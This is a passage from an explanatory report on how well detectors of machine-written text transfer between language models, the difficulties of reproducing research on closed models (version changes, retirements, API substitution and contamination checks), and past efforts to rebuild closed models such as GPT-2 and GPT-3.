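The failures on GPT-3 in the third column don't establish that a detector needs samples from the right model, because they could be due to the change of model, the change in sampling settings or both. OpenAI had generated the GPT-3 samples with top-p at 0.85, and neither GPT-2 dataset used that method. Changing the settings alone was enough to make these detectors fail. The detector trained on unadjusted text from the largest GPT-2 scored 48.9% on the same model's top-k text, and the one trained on top-k text scored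 38.2% on unadjusted text.

The last column also shows a problem with thresholds. The detector trained on the smallest GPT-2's top-k text had an AUROC of 0.77 on GPT-3, not far below the matched detector's 0.86. It ranked machine text above human text fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A few dozen labelled GPT-3 samples might have been enough to correct the threshold, though they couldn't have helped the other detectors much.

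GPT-3 was also no harder to detect than the largest GPT-2, even though it has over 100 times as many parameters and the detector had less than a hundredth as many training samples. Fröhling and Zubiaga had expected the opposite and suggest that the sampling method made up for the larger model and smaller training set. The GPT-3 test set contained only 402 texts, so its 77.9% has a margin of error of about four points either way and is effectively the same as the largest GPT-2's 75.9%.

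Adding samples from other models didn't make up for the shortage. A detector trained on all the datasets scored 51% on GPT-3, whose samples were only a small part of the training data.

### Samples from a paid service

Once a model is on sale, anyone who can pay for it can collect its text. One early dataset contains 26,903 ChatGPT answers, gathered by automating its web page. Antoun, Mouilleron and colleagues trained detectors on these answers in *Towards a Robust Detection of Language Model Generated Text* (2023). The English detector had an F1 score of 99.9% on answers of the same kind but 67% on single sentences, while one trained on sentences scored 98% on them. When spelling mistakes were added, the share of English ChatGPT answers detected fell from nearly all to 79%.

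Antoun and colleagues built their French detector by translating the English collection. It wrongly flagged about 11% of a random set of French question-and-answer pages. They suspect it was reacting to traces of machine translation in those pages, a problem that buying more samples wouldn't have corrected.

A customer who buys samples chooses the prompts, and these may differ from the ones that students or spammers use. The developer of a chat product may also add hidden instructions that change the style of the answers, so text from the API can differ from text that the same model writes in the product. And the developer can replace the model at any time. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, call this last problem generative distribution drift and apply a standard limit from machine learning theory:

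error on new text ≤ error on old text + ½ × d + λ

Here d measures how easily classifiers of the same type could tell the old data from the new, and λ is the smallest combined error any one of them could achieve on both. A detector is safe to keep using if d and λ are both small. Estimating d requires samples from the new model.

Studies disagree on how much accuracy detectors lose when models change. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) covers detectors trained separately on essays from seven OpenAI models, up to GPT-5. Each worked well on its own model, and many also worked well on the others, which suggests that related models share a style. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) is more pessimistic. It covers 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and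 August 2026, and compares detectors retrained for each version with detectors trained only on earlier ones. The models in that study rewrote abstracts by human authors instead of writing from scratch, so less of the final text was machine-generated.

Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained a detector using human text from 2010 or earlier and ran it on research abstracts written before ChatGPT. The detector labelled 2.3% of sentences from 2010 as machine-written and 15.1% of sentences from 2020. Recent human samples would solve this, but since 2022 it has been hard to be sure that a new text is human, and even full access to the models does not help with that.

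Contracts add a further restriction. OpenAI, for example, bans using its models' output to develop competing models. A classifier that only labels text "human" or "machine" does not obviously compete with ChatGPT, although OpenAI has offered its own detector. The ban is more likely to apply to methods such as DALD, which trains an open language model to imitate a closed model's probabilities. Despite such terms, researchers and companies have continued to collect text from closed models to build and test detectors. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduced the MIRAGE benchmark, which uses text from 17 models, 13 of them proprietary.

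Fu and colleagues also propose a way to make detectors less dependent on particular samples. They argue that earlier methods train a scoring model to imitate the models that wrote the training data. Their method instead trains on the detection score that Fast-DetectGPT computes, pushing it towards zero for human text and towards a fixed positive number for machine text. With the same samples and base model, this closed up to 70% of the gap between the earlier methods' results and a perfect result.

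### OpenAI's own classifier

The developer of a closed model does not have these supply problems. On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free detector, described in its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The detector was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. The machine texts came from OpenAI's own models and those of other organisations.

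On a set of difficult English texts, OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would correctly flag 26 essays and wrongly flag 81 at those rates. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

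Having the model and an unlimited supply of its text was therefore not enough for OpenAI to produce a usable detector. The episode is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have done with ChatGPT's probabilities. OpenAI's description of the tool mentions only training on samples, and the tool had to cover many models, including some whose probabilities OpenAI didn't have.

### RAID

Most developers of detectors test them on text they have generated themselves. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built a shared test with more than 6 million texts from 11 models, in eight genres and with four combinations of sampling settings. They gave each of 12 detectors a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught:

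| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on ChatGPT | 36.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 30.0% | 17.7% | 69.9% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% |
| Originality.ai | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% |
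| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% |

OpenAI's 2019 detector (first row) caught nearly all of GPT-2's text but only a third of the newer GPT-4's. GPTZero, a commercial product, did better on GPT-4 than on GPT-2, and Dugan and colleagues inferred from this pattern which models' output the company had trained it on. Binoculars, which needs no labelled samples, did about as well as the commercial detectors on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

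Whether a model was open or closed didn't determine how easy its text was to detect. Several detectors identified GPT-4's text much more easily than text from base Mistral, an open-weight model not trained for conversation. Text from the chat version of Mistral was also easy to detect, so conversational training seems to give text a recognisable style.

Part of the difference comes from the test design. Some of the open models' texts were generated with a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. This penalty lowered detection by up to 38 points. The closed models' APIs offered slightly different penalties instead, which the test didn't use. Open-weight models give someone who wants to avoid detection more settings to experiment with, which offsets some of the advantage that open weights give detector builders.

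Small changes to the text could also defeat a good detector. Replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85% to 9%, but left GPTZero's almost unchanged at 66%. The GPT-2 detector caught more text after paraphrasing, perhaps because the paraphrasing model dated from the same period as GPT-2 and was trained on similar data.

### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

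Companies that sell detectors now claim very low error rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their figures, including 99.98% accuracy on machine text for Pangram and a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero. Results from two independent tests were fairly close to these claims for ordinary text.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from six genres and matching texts from GPT-4.1, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, tested newer versions of the same detectors on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch compared plain prompts with prompts that gave the model five samples of a particular author's work and asked it to imitate that author.

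| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | Machine text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | Plain machine text missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 31–78% | 1–51% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

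The 2025 ranges cover different genres and, for missed text, different models. The commercial companies achieved this on closed models without the weights or a matched set of probabilities. This counts against the strong form of Zellers and colleagues' argument, because a detector evidently doesn't have to be built on the generator. Pangram trains on human texts paired with close machine-written imitations, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). It also finds human texts that resemble machine writing and adds them to the training data, which reduces false positives.

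The 2025 figures are a best case, since Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold for each genre using the test texts themselves. They also tried a stricter standard, a 0.5% cap on false positives, which only Pangram met while still catching nearly all the machine text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranks Pangram first, with a score of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. ImBD, an open detector, tied with Originality.ai, a paid one, at 0.897.

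With no false positives among 495 human passages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 false accusations in 10,000 essays. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no false positives for Pangram and GPTZero, but it tested only 200 human texts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Those texts came from RAID, which has been public since 2024, so the companies may have trained their detectors on them. Confirming GPTZero's figure of 0.08% would take about 3,750 human texts with no false positives.

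The imitation results matter more for schools, because a student can easily give a model five old essays. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. The same detectors caught almost everything those models wrote from a plain prompt, so the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

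Real documents are harder to judge than test passages, and nobody knows the correct label for most of them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as machine-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the articles labelled human but only 392 of those labelled machine-written. At least one detector was wrong about each of the other 118.

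University admissions essays from before ChatGPT provide a cleaner check on false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as false positives. A school that treats every verdict other than "human" as an accusation would falsely accuse many more applicants than the published rates suggest.

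The leading detectors are themselves closed products. Outsiders can't see their training data, and published accounts of how they work don't always agree. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on how predictable a text is and how much that varies, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a neural network trained on human and machine text. Companies can also update their detectors without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test on the same texts may get a different result.

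### Models used only inside a company

Some models never go on sale, but their developers may use them to write code, reports or training data. Some of that text can reach the public without a label. Outsiders then have no samples they know came from the model, so they have to rely on detectors trained on the output of related models.

The older experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy detectors lose on models they weren't trained on. A detector trained on the smallest GPT-2 was right about 79% of the time on text from the largest, compared with 96% for one trained on the largest itself. The essay detectors transferred better between OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025. Text from an internal model one step beyond a public one may therefore be fairly easy to detect, but text from a model trained in a new way may not be. Outsiders can't use the formula for drift to predict this, because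 d is unknown without text from the new model.

Outsiders can still measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, since that requires only human text, but without labelled samples from the internal model they can't measure how much of its text the detector misses. If the detector labels a company's announcement as human, outsiders can't tell whether a person wrote it or the detector missed the model's text.

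## Repeating a study on a closed model

A researcher who reruns an experiment and gets a different result wants to know whether the original study was wrong. That is hard to settle if the model may have changed in between. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from a closed model:

- Versions change or disappear. In March 2026 there were three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the one that customers got by default could change with each release.
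- Outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it. A language model with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a chat product's arithmetic score may reveal little about the model inside it. The product may also add hidden instructions, web search, filters or memories of earlier chats.
- The service withholds information that the study needs. To test whether a model has learned grammar, researchers compare the probability of a correct sentence with that of a nearly identical incorrect one. Without log-probabilities they have to ask the model which sentence is correct, and that tests its ability to answer questions about language. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models are better at such questions, so the substitute test may overrate closed models.

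How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to establish:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Find solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with stable versions | Yes |
| Compare models | Only with stable versions and a way to separate the model from its software | Yes |
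| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only with all three problems solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal states | No | Sometimes, though it may take the training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that met these conditions. Their conditions for versions are that customers can choose an exact one, use it for a reasonable period and have some assurance that it hasn't changed. Developers already partly meet these by selling dated versions, called snapshots. If a study names its snapshot, other researchers can repeat it while that snapshot is available, but they have to trust that the label is accurate.

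Hardware, software and numerical precision can all affect a model's output, so even open weights don't guarantee identical results. But researchers using an open model can record their setup and keep a copy of the weights. Developers of closed models rarely disclose the hardware, software or precision they use.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known test of version changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime, and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The June GPT-4 had mostly stopped showing its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about 4.

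The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied with "Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?" in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would score 100%. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

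The models weren't doing the arithmetic. In one transcript, GPT-4 listed the primes to divide by but didn't try any of them before answering that none worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but found no evidence of lost capability. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, and developers can then change its behaviour cheaply and often through fine-tuning.

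Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 composites. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, and assumes that the results on primes stayed the same:

| Snapshot | 500 primes, first version | 1,000 numbers, revised version | Implied accuracy on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 91.8% |
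| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on the revised test. The June GPT-4 scored barely above that, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the March GPT-4 scored much higher, which conflicts with it. The choice of composites may explain the discrepancy, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. If the revised test included numbers like 14,385, a model could spot many composites from the last digit.

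GPT-4's accuracy on this task therefore still fell, but by 33 points instead of 95. But it may have fallen because the model stopped reasoning before it answered, and a different prompt might have restored it.

The coding test has a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which alone could make a program fail. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test didn't measure whether the code was correct. On a set of visual puzzles, the two versions gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

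For someone repeating a study, it makes little difference whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. Either way, the same prompt sent to "GPT-4" three months later could give a very different result. Chen and colleagues could trace the difference to the change in model version because OpenAI still offered both snapshots.

### What happens when a model retires

OpenAI's schedule for those four snapshots, in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, was:

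| Snapshot | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |

The GPT-4 snapshots lasted about three years, but OpenAI gave much less warning before withdrawing its Codex models, which write computer code. On 20 March 2023 it announced that it would shut them down, including code-davinci-002, on 23 March. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but a researcher who did so and got a different result couldn't tell whether the cause was the new model or a problem with the original paper.

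An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Codex had been a free and limited beta from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. OpenAI also agreed to let researchers apply for continued access for a limited, unspecified time. Its schedule lists code-davinci-002 a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so the extension probably lasted about nine months.

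OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on that date too. It recommended Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 as replacements, then scheduled those for shutdown on 28 September 2026. These shutdowns affect much of the research on detection. Mitchell and colleagues' tests of DetectGPT used the original GPT-3, and Wong and colleagues' 2026 tests of Glimpse used Davinci-002.

Current schedules leave little time to repeat a study:

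| Model | Released | End of standard API access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Some of its customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, and peer review of a paper can easily take longer than that.

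Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies". Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, but the commitment doesn't give outsiders access in the meantime.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but researchers can still request API access to it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, and makes no similar promise for others.

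Providers can also remove settings that a study used. Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation between runs. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and earlier versions reject any non-default value for these settings on its newer models. Researchers extending such a study to a current Claude model therefore can't use the original settings.

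### Checking which model an API serves

Many researchers access closed models through resellers, which could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's scores would reveal a switch, but customers need log-probabilities to compute it. Other checks use only what an ordinary customer can see.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, compares text from a trusted API with text from a suspect one. The tester sends both the same prompts many times and checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Suppose the trusted API continues "The soup is" with "hot" in 30 of 100 tries, and the suspect API does so in 50 of 100. If both served the same model, a gap that wide would occur less than 1% of the time. The real test compares longer replies to many prompts.

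Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. In between are questions that one model answers consistently but others often answer differently. A model might always give 1887 as the opening year of a small railway station that really opened in 1884, and the repeated mistake helps to identify it. The check has three steps:

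1. Ask the developer's own API for obscure numerical facts, and keep those it repeats consistently under different prompts and settings.
2. Ask them all again and count how often the model disagrees with its earlier answers. Take a cautious upper limit on that rate, p₀.
3. Put the same questions to the suspect API and count the mismatches, k, among n valid answers. Flag the API if an honest one would produce that many less than 5% of the time:

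P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of 681 questions. That puts p₀ at about 6.4%, and a reseller fails if about 8% or more of its answers don't match.

In tests on 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or effort, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. Checking GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the first two steps. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 models sold through six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of them advertised as Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Still, researchers who gather data through a reseller may be studying a different model from the one they name.

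Fang and colleagues compared their own method with model equality testing under hidden instructions, different temperatures and other changes that an honest reseller might make. Both methods caught all 60 substitutions, but model equality testing also flagged 29 of 30 honest APIs, while their method flagged none. Those false alarms would be a serious problem for anyone accusing a reseller of fraud, but they are less of a problem for someone repeating a study, because a hidden instruction or a different temperature can change the results even if the model is the same.

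The knowledge check relies on the developer's own API being genuine, so it doesn't by itself show whether the developer has changed the model. Researchers could save the questions and answers when they run a study, then ask the same questions later. A close match would suggest that the model hasn't changed, but fine-tuning can alter a model's behavior without altering the facts it recalls. Researchers can't repeat the check once the developer retires the model.

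Comparing token counts was cheaper but did not work as well. APIs often report how many tokens a prompt contains, and models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, should produce matching counts once the fixed number of tokens added by hidden instructions is subtracted. If one API counts 12, 30 and 51 tokens for three texts and another counts 19, 37 and 58, the difference is always 7, which suggests that they share a tokenizer.

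Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts could identify models from the same family. Each pair of models was scored by the share of 30 texts that had the most common difference between the two models' counts. On 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones. Only six of 12 new pairs could be scored, mainly because of rate limits and APIs that left out the counts. Those six included four related pairs, of which the method recognised two, missing a pair of Qwen models and a pair from DeepSeek.

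Even a perfect match in token counts would do little to help replication. A developer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it but keep the same tokenizer, so the token counts stay the same.

### Checking whether a model has seen the test

A benchmark score can be repeatable and still misleading if the model's training data included the questions. Researchers call this contamination. The direct check is to search that data, which most developers don't publish, and many indirect checks need log-probabilities.

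Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, found a way to test for contamination using only the tokens a model writes. They give the model the start of a document and see whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to improve the predictions if the document is new to the model and worsen them if the model has memorised it. In one example, the extracts corrected 10 predictions and spoiled 1 in an unseen patent, but corrected 2 and spoiled 11 in a patent from the training data.

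Only about a tenth of positions change in this way, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues check 16 positions per document, chosen from wording that the document shares with the extracts. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUROC of 0.95. Three earlier methods that used only text scored between 0.56 and 0.73, and the best method that used log-probabilities scored 0.96. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so differences between old and new text may explain some of the separation.

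The method depends on prefill, a feature that lets a customer write the opening of the model's reply. Without it, a chat model tends to respond to the document instead of continuing it. Some providers have withdrawn prefill for their newer models, so outsiders can't run the audit in its current form on those models.

The method didn't work well on recent models that still had the feature. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions when they had no extracts to follow. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference in results between datasets they had probably seen and datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues published in November 2026, and Sonnet 4.5 was retired on the last day of that month.

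### Where closed models are still useful

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for several kinds of research. One is an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a task. If a closed model translates a difficult text well, the result stands even if a later version fails. Researchers can also use a closed model's score as a rough upper bound when they compare open models.

Closed models can also find solutions that others can check, such as mathematical proofs. A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step, and its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof. Anyone can rerun the check after the developer retires the model. However, the proof doesn't show how often the model solves such problems, and repeating an estimate of that rate would again require access to the same version of the model.

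Researchers who study how AI affects people also have good reason to use the products that people use. They may learn little about ChatGPT from an experiment on whether an older open model changes users' opinions. A single harmful reply from a popular product can matter too, even though it doesn't show how common such replies are.

Research on abilities that only closed models have is a harder case. Michaelov and colleagues respond that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model, because claims about performance need evidence that outsiders often can't get. This is a fair objection to ranking models, but it is less convincing as advice for someone studying an ability that no open model has, since a closed model can establish that the ability exists, according to the paper's own table.

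Cost is a weaker reason to choose a closed model. Commercial services host open-weight models cheaply, and publicly funded services in the United States and Europe let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open models for free.

Researchers who use a closed model can make their work easier to check by recording the version, date and settings, and by publishing every prompt and reply. Chen and colleagues released their questions and the models' answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor read the transcripts and find that GPT-4 had skipped the division. Others can still check the transcripts, although OpenAI has retired the models.

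## Rebuilding a closed model

If a developer retires a closed model or never allows the access a study needs, outsiders can try to train a model that behaves like it. They need training data, the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers), a training recipe, computing power, and people who can keep a long training run going. The recipe includes settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text the model processes for each step).

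OpenAI disclosed more of this for GPT-3 than it had for GPT-2, but very little for GPT-4:

| | GPT-2 paper, 2019 | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source and size, with few details of the cleaning | Sources, proportions and filtering | Public and licensed data, with no details |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes, for all eight sizes | "Transformer-style", the standard design, with no size |
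| Recipe | Partly | Mostly, including learning rates, batch sizes and number of tokens | The general stages only |
| Computing power | No | Total amount and type of chip | No |
| Staff | Six named authors | 31 named authors | Names of contributors |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives competition and safety as the reasons for the omissions. OpenAI planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), documentation of later models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages.

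### Two copies of GPT-2

In spring 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimates that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in cloud bills. Google donated the expensive part, which was about a week on a cluster of its own chips. The cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Leahy had never worked with those chips or with transformers before.

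Leahy had to guess several details that the GPT-2 paper did not make clear: how the learning rate changed during training, how OpenAI joined documents together, and how it used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Leahy also chose a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, because the usual one needed too much memory. Leahy's training text came from newer Reddit links than OpenAI's.

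With OpenAI's help, Leahy then compared the two models and published the perplexities in *Addendum* (2019). Lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The copy's perplexity was about 13 times as high as GPT-2's, which means it typically gave the right word about a thirteenth of the probability. Leahy thought the copy probably wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, although it had as many parameters as the full-size GPT-2 and was trained with at least as much hardware. He blamed the training setup and settings, and believed the faults were easy to fix.

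Leahy had intended to publish the model on 1 July but announced on 13 June that it would stay private (Leahy, 2019). Later that year, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own replication of GPT-2. Like Leahy, they had no experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

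The Brown students also had to make their own training data. OpenAI had described GPT-2's data as 8 million web pages but had not released it, and the students had tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. So they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia pages and anything under 128 tokens. When OpenAI later published a sample of its data, some documents were as short as 40 tokens.

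Their copy probably came closer than Leahy's because they used a better training method. They adapted the published code for Grover, the news-writing model from the earlier detection experiments, and barely changed its settings. Grover's largest version was the same size as GPT-2's, so those settings were already known to work at that scale. But the two copies were also trained on different data, and nobody ran an experiment to separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

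The students' dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model and was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023). Training has also become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model like the smallest GPT-2 on one server with eight chips.

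### From GPT-Neo to BLOOM

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, too large for two students with donated hardware to rebuild. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, worked toward it in stages. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-J's developers reported that it nearly matched the GPT-3 version of similar size on tests where the model is given no worked examples. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, followed in 2022. Leahy, who had kept the GPT-2 copy private, helped create it.

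*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a detailed paper helps outsiders build a model similar to a closed one. The team couldn't feasibly test many settings for a 20-billion-parameter model, so they took GPT-3's as a guide. Because OpenAI hadn't trained a model of that size, the team chose a learning rate between those of its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. They copied the batch size of the largest GPT-3, about 3.15 million tokens.

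The GPT-NeoX team didn't try to match GPT-3 in every respect. Their model had a newer way of representing word order, a new tokenizer and a simpler arrangement of layers. It was trained on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and subtitles. The team considered the difference in training data the largest uncertainty they knew of in comparing their results with GPT-3's. They also weren't certain which sizes of GPT-3 they were comparing against, because OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the models in its API.

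OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, was the most direct attempt to match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) largely followed GPT-3's published architecture and settings. They assembled about 180 billion tokens of training data from the Pile, Reddit conversations and the data behind RoBERTa. Researchers could download versions with up to 66 billion parameters but had to apply for access to the largest.

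Meta also published the logbook of the training run, which records problems and fixes that papers usually leave out. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, shot up instead of falling, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tried a different optimizer partway through, but progress stalled and they switched back. Another team following the published settings exactly would still need people who could recognise and respond to such problems.

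Given no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests and did worse on three. Most of the remaining results were too erratic to interpret. On one test, MultiRC, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's API, and they suspected that OpenAI had set up the test differently. A team rebuilding a closed model can therefore fail to match a published score because it is unclear how the score was measured, even if the new model is good.

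BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the international BigScience project, followed later in 2022. It was similar to GPT-3 in size but learned from text in 46 human languages, while GPT-3's training text was mostly English. BLOOM was a useful open alternative, but the difference in training text made it unlikely to match GPT-3's behavior closely.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later model family, lists the chip-hours for OPT and BLOOM, and *BLOOM* (2022) compares their energy use. The GPT-NeoX figure below is a calculation from its reported speed and number of training steps, and the rent assumes $2 per chip-hour:

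| | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on Nvidia A100 chips | About 135,000 | 809,472 | 1,082,880 |
| Rent | $270,000 | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Energy | Not compared | 324 MWh | 433 MWh |

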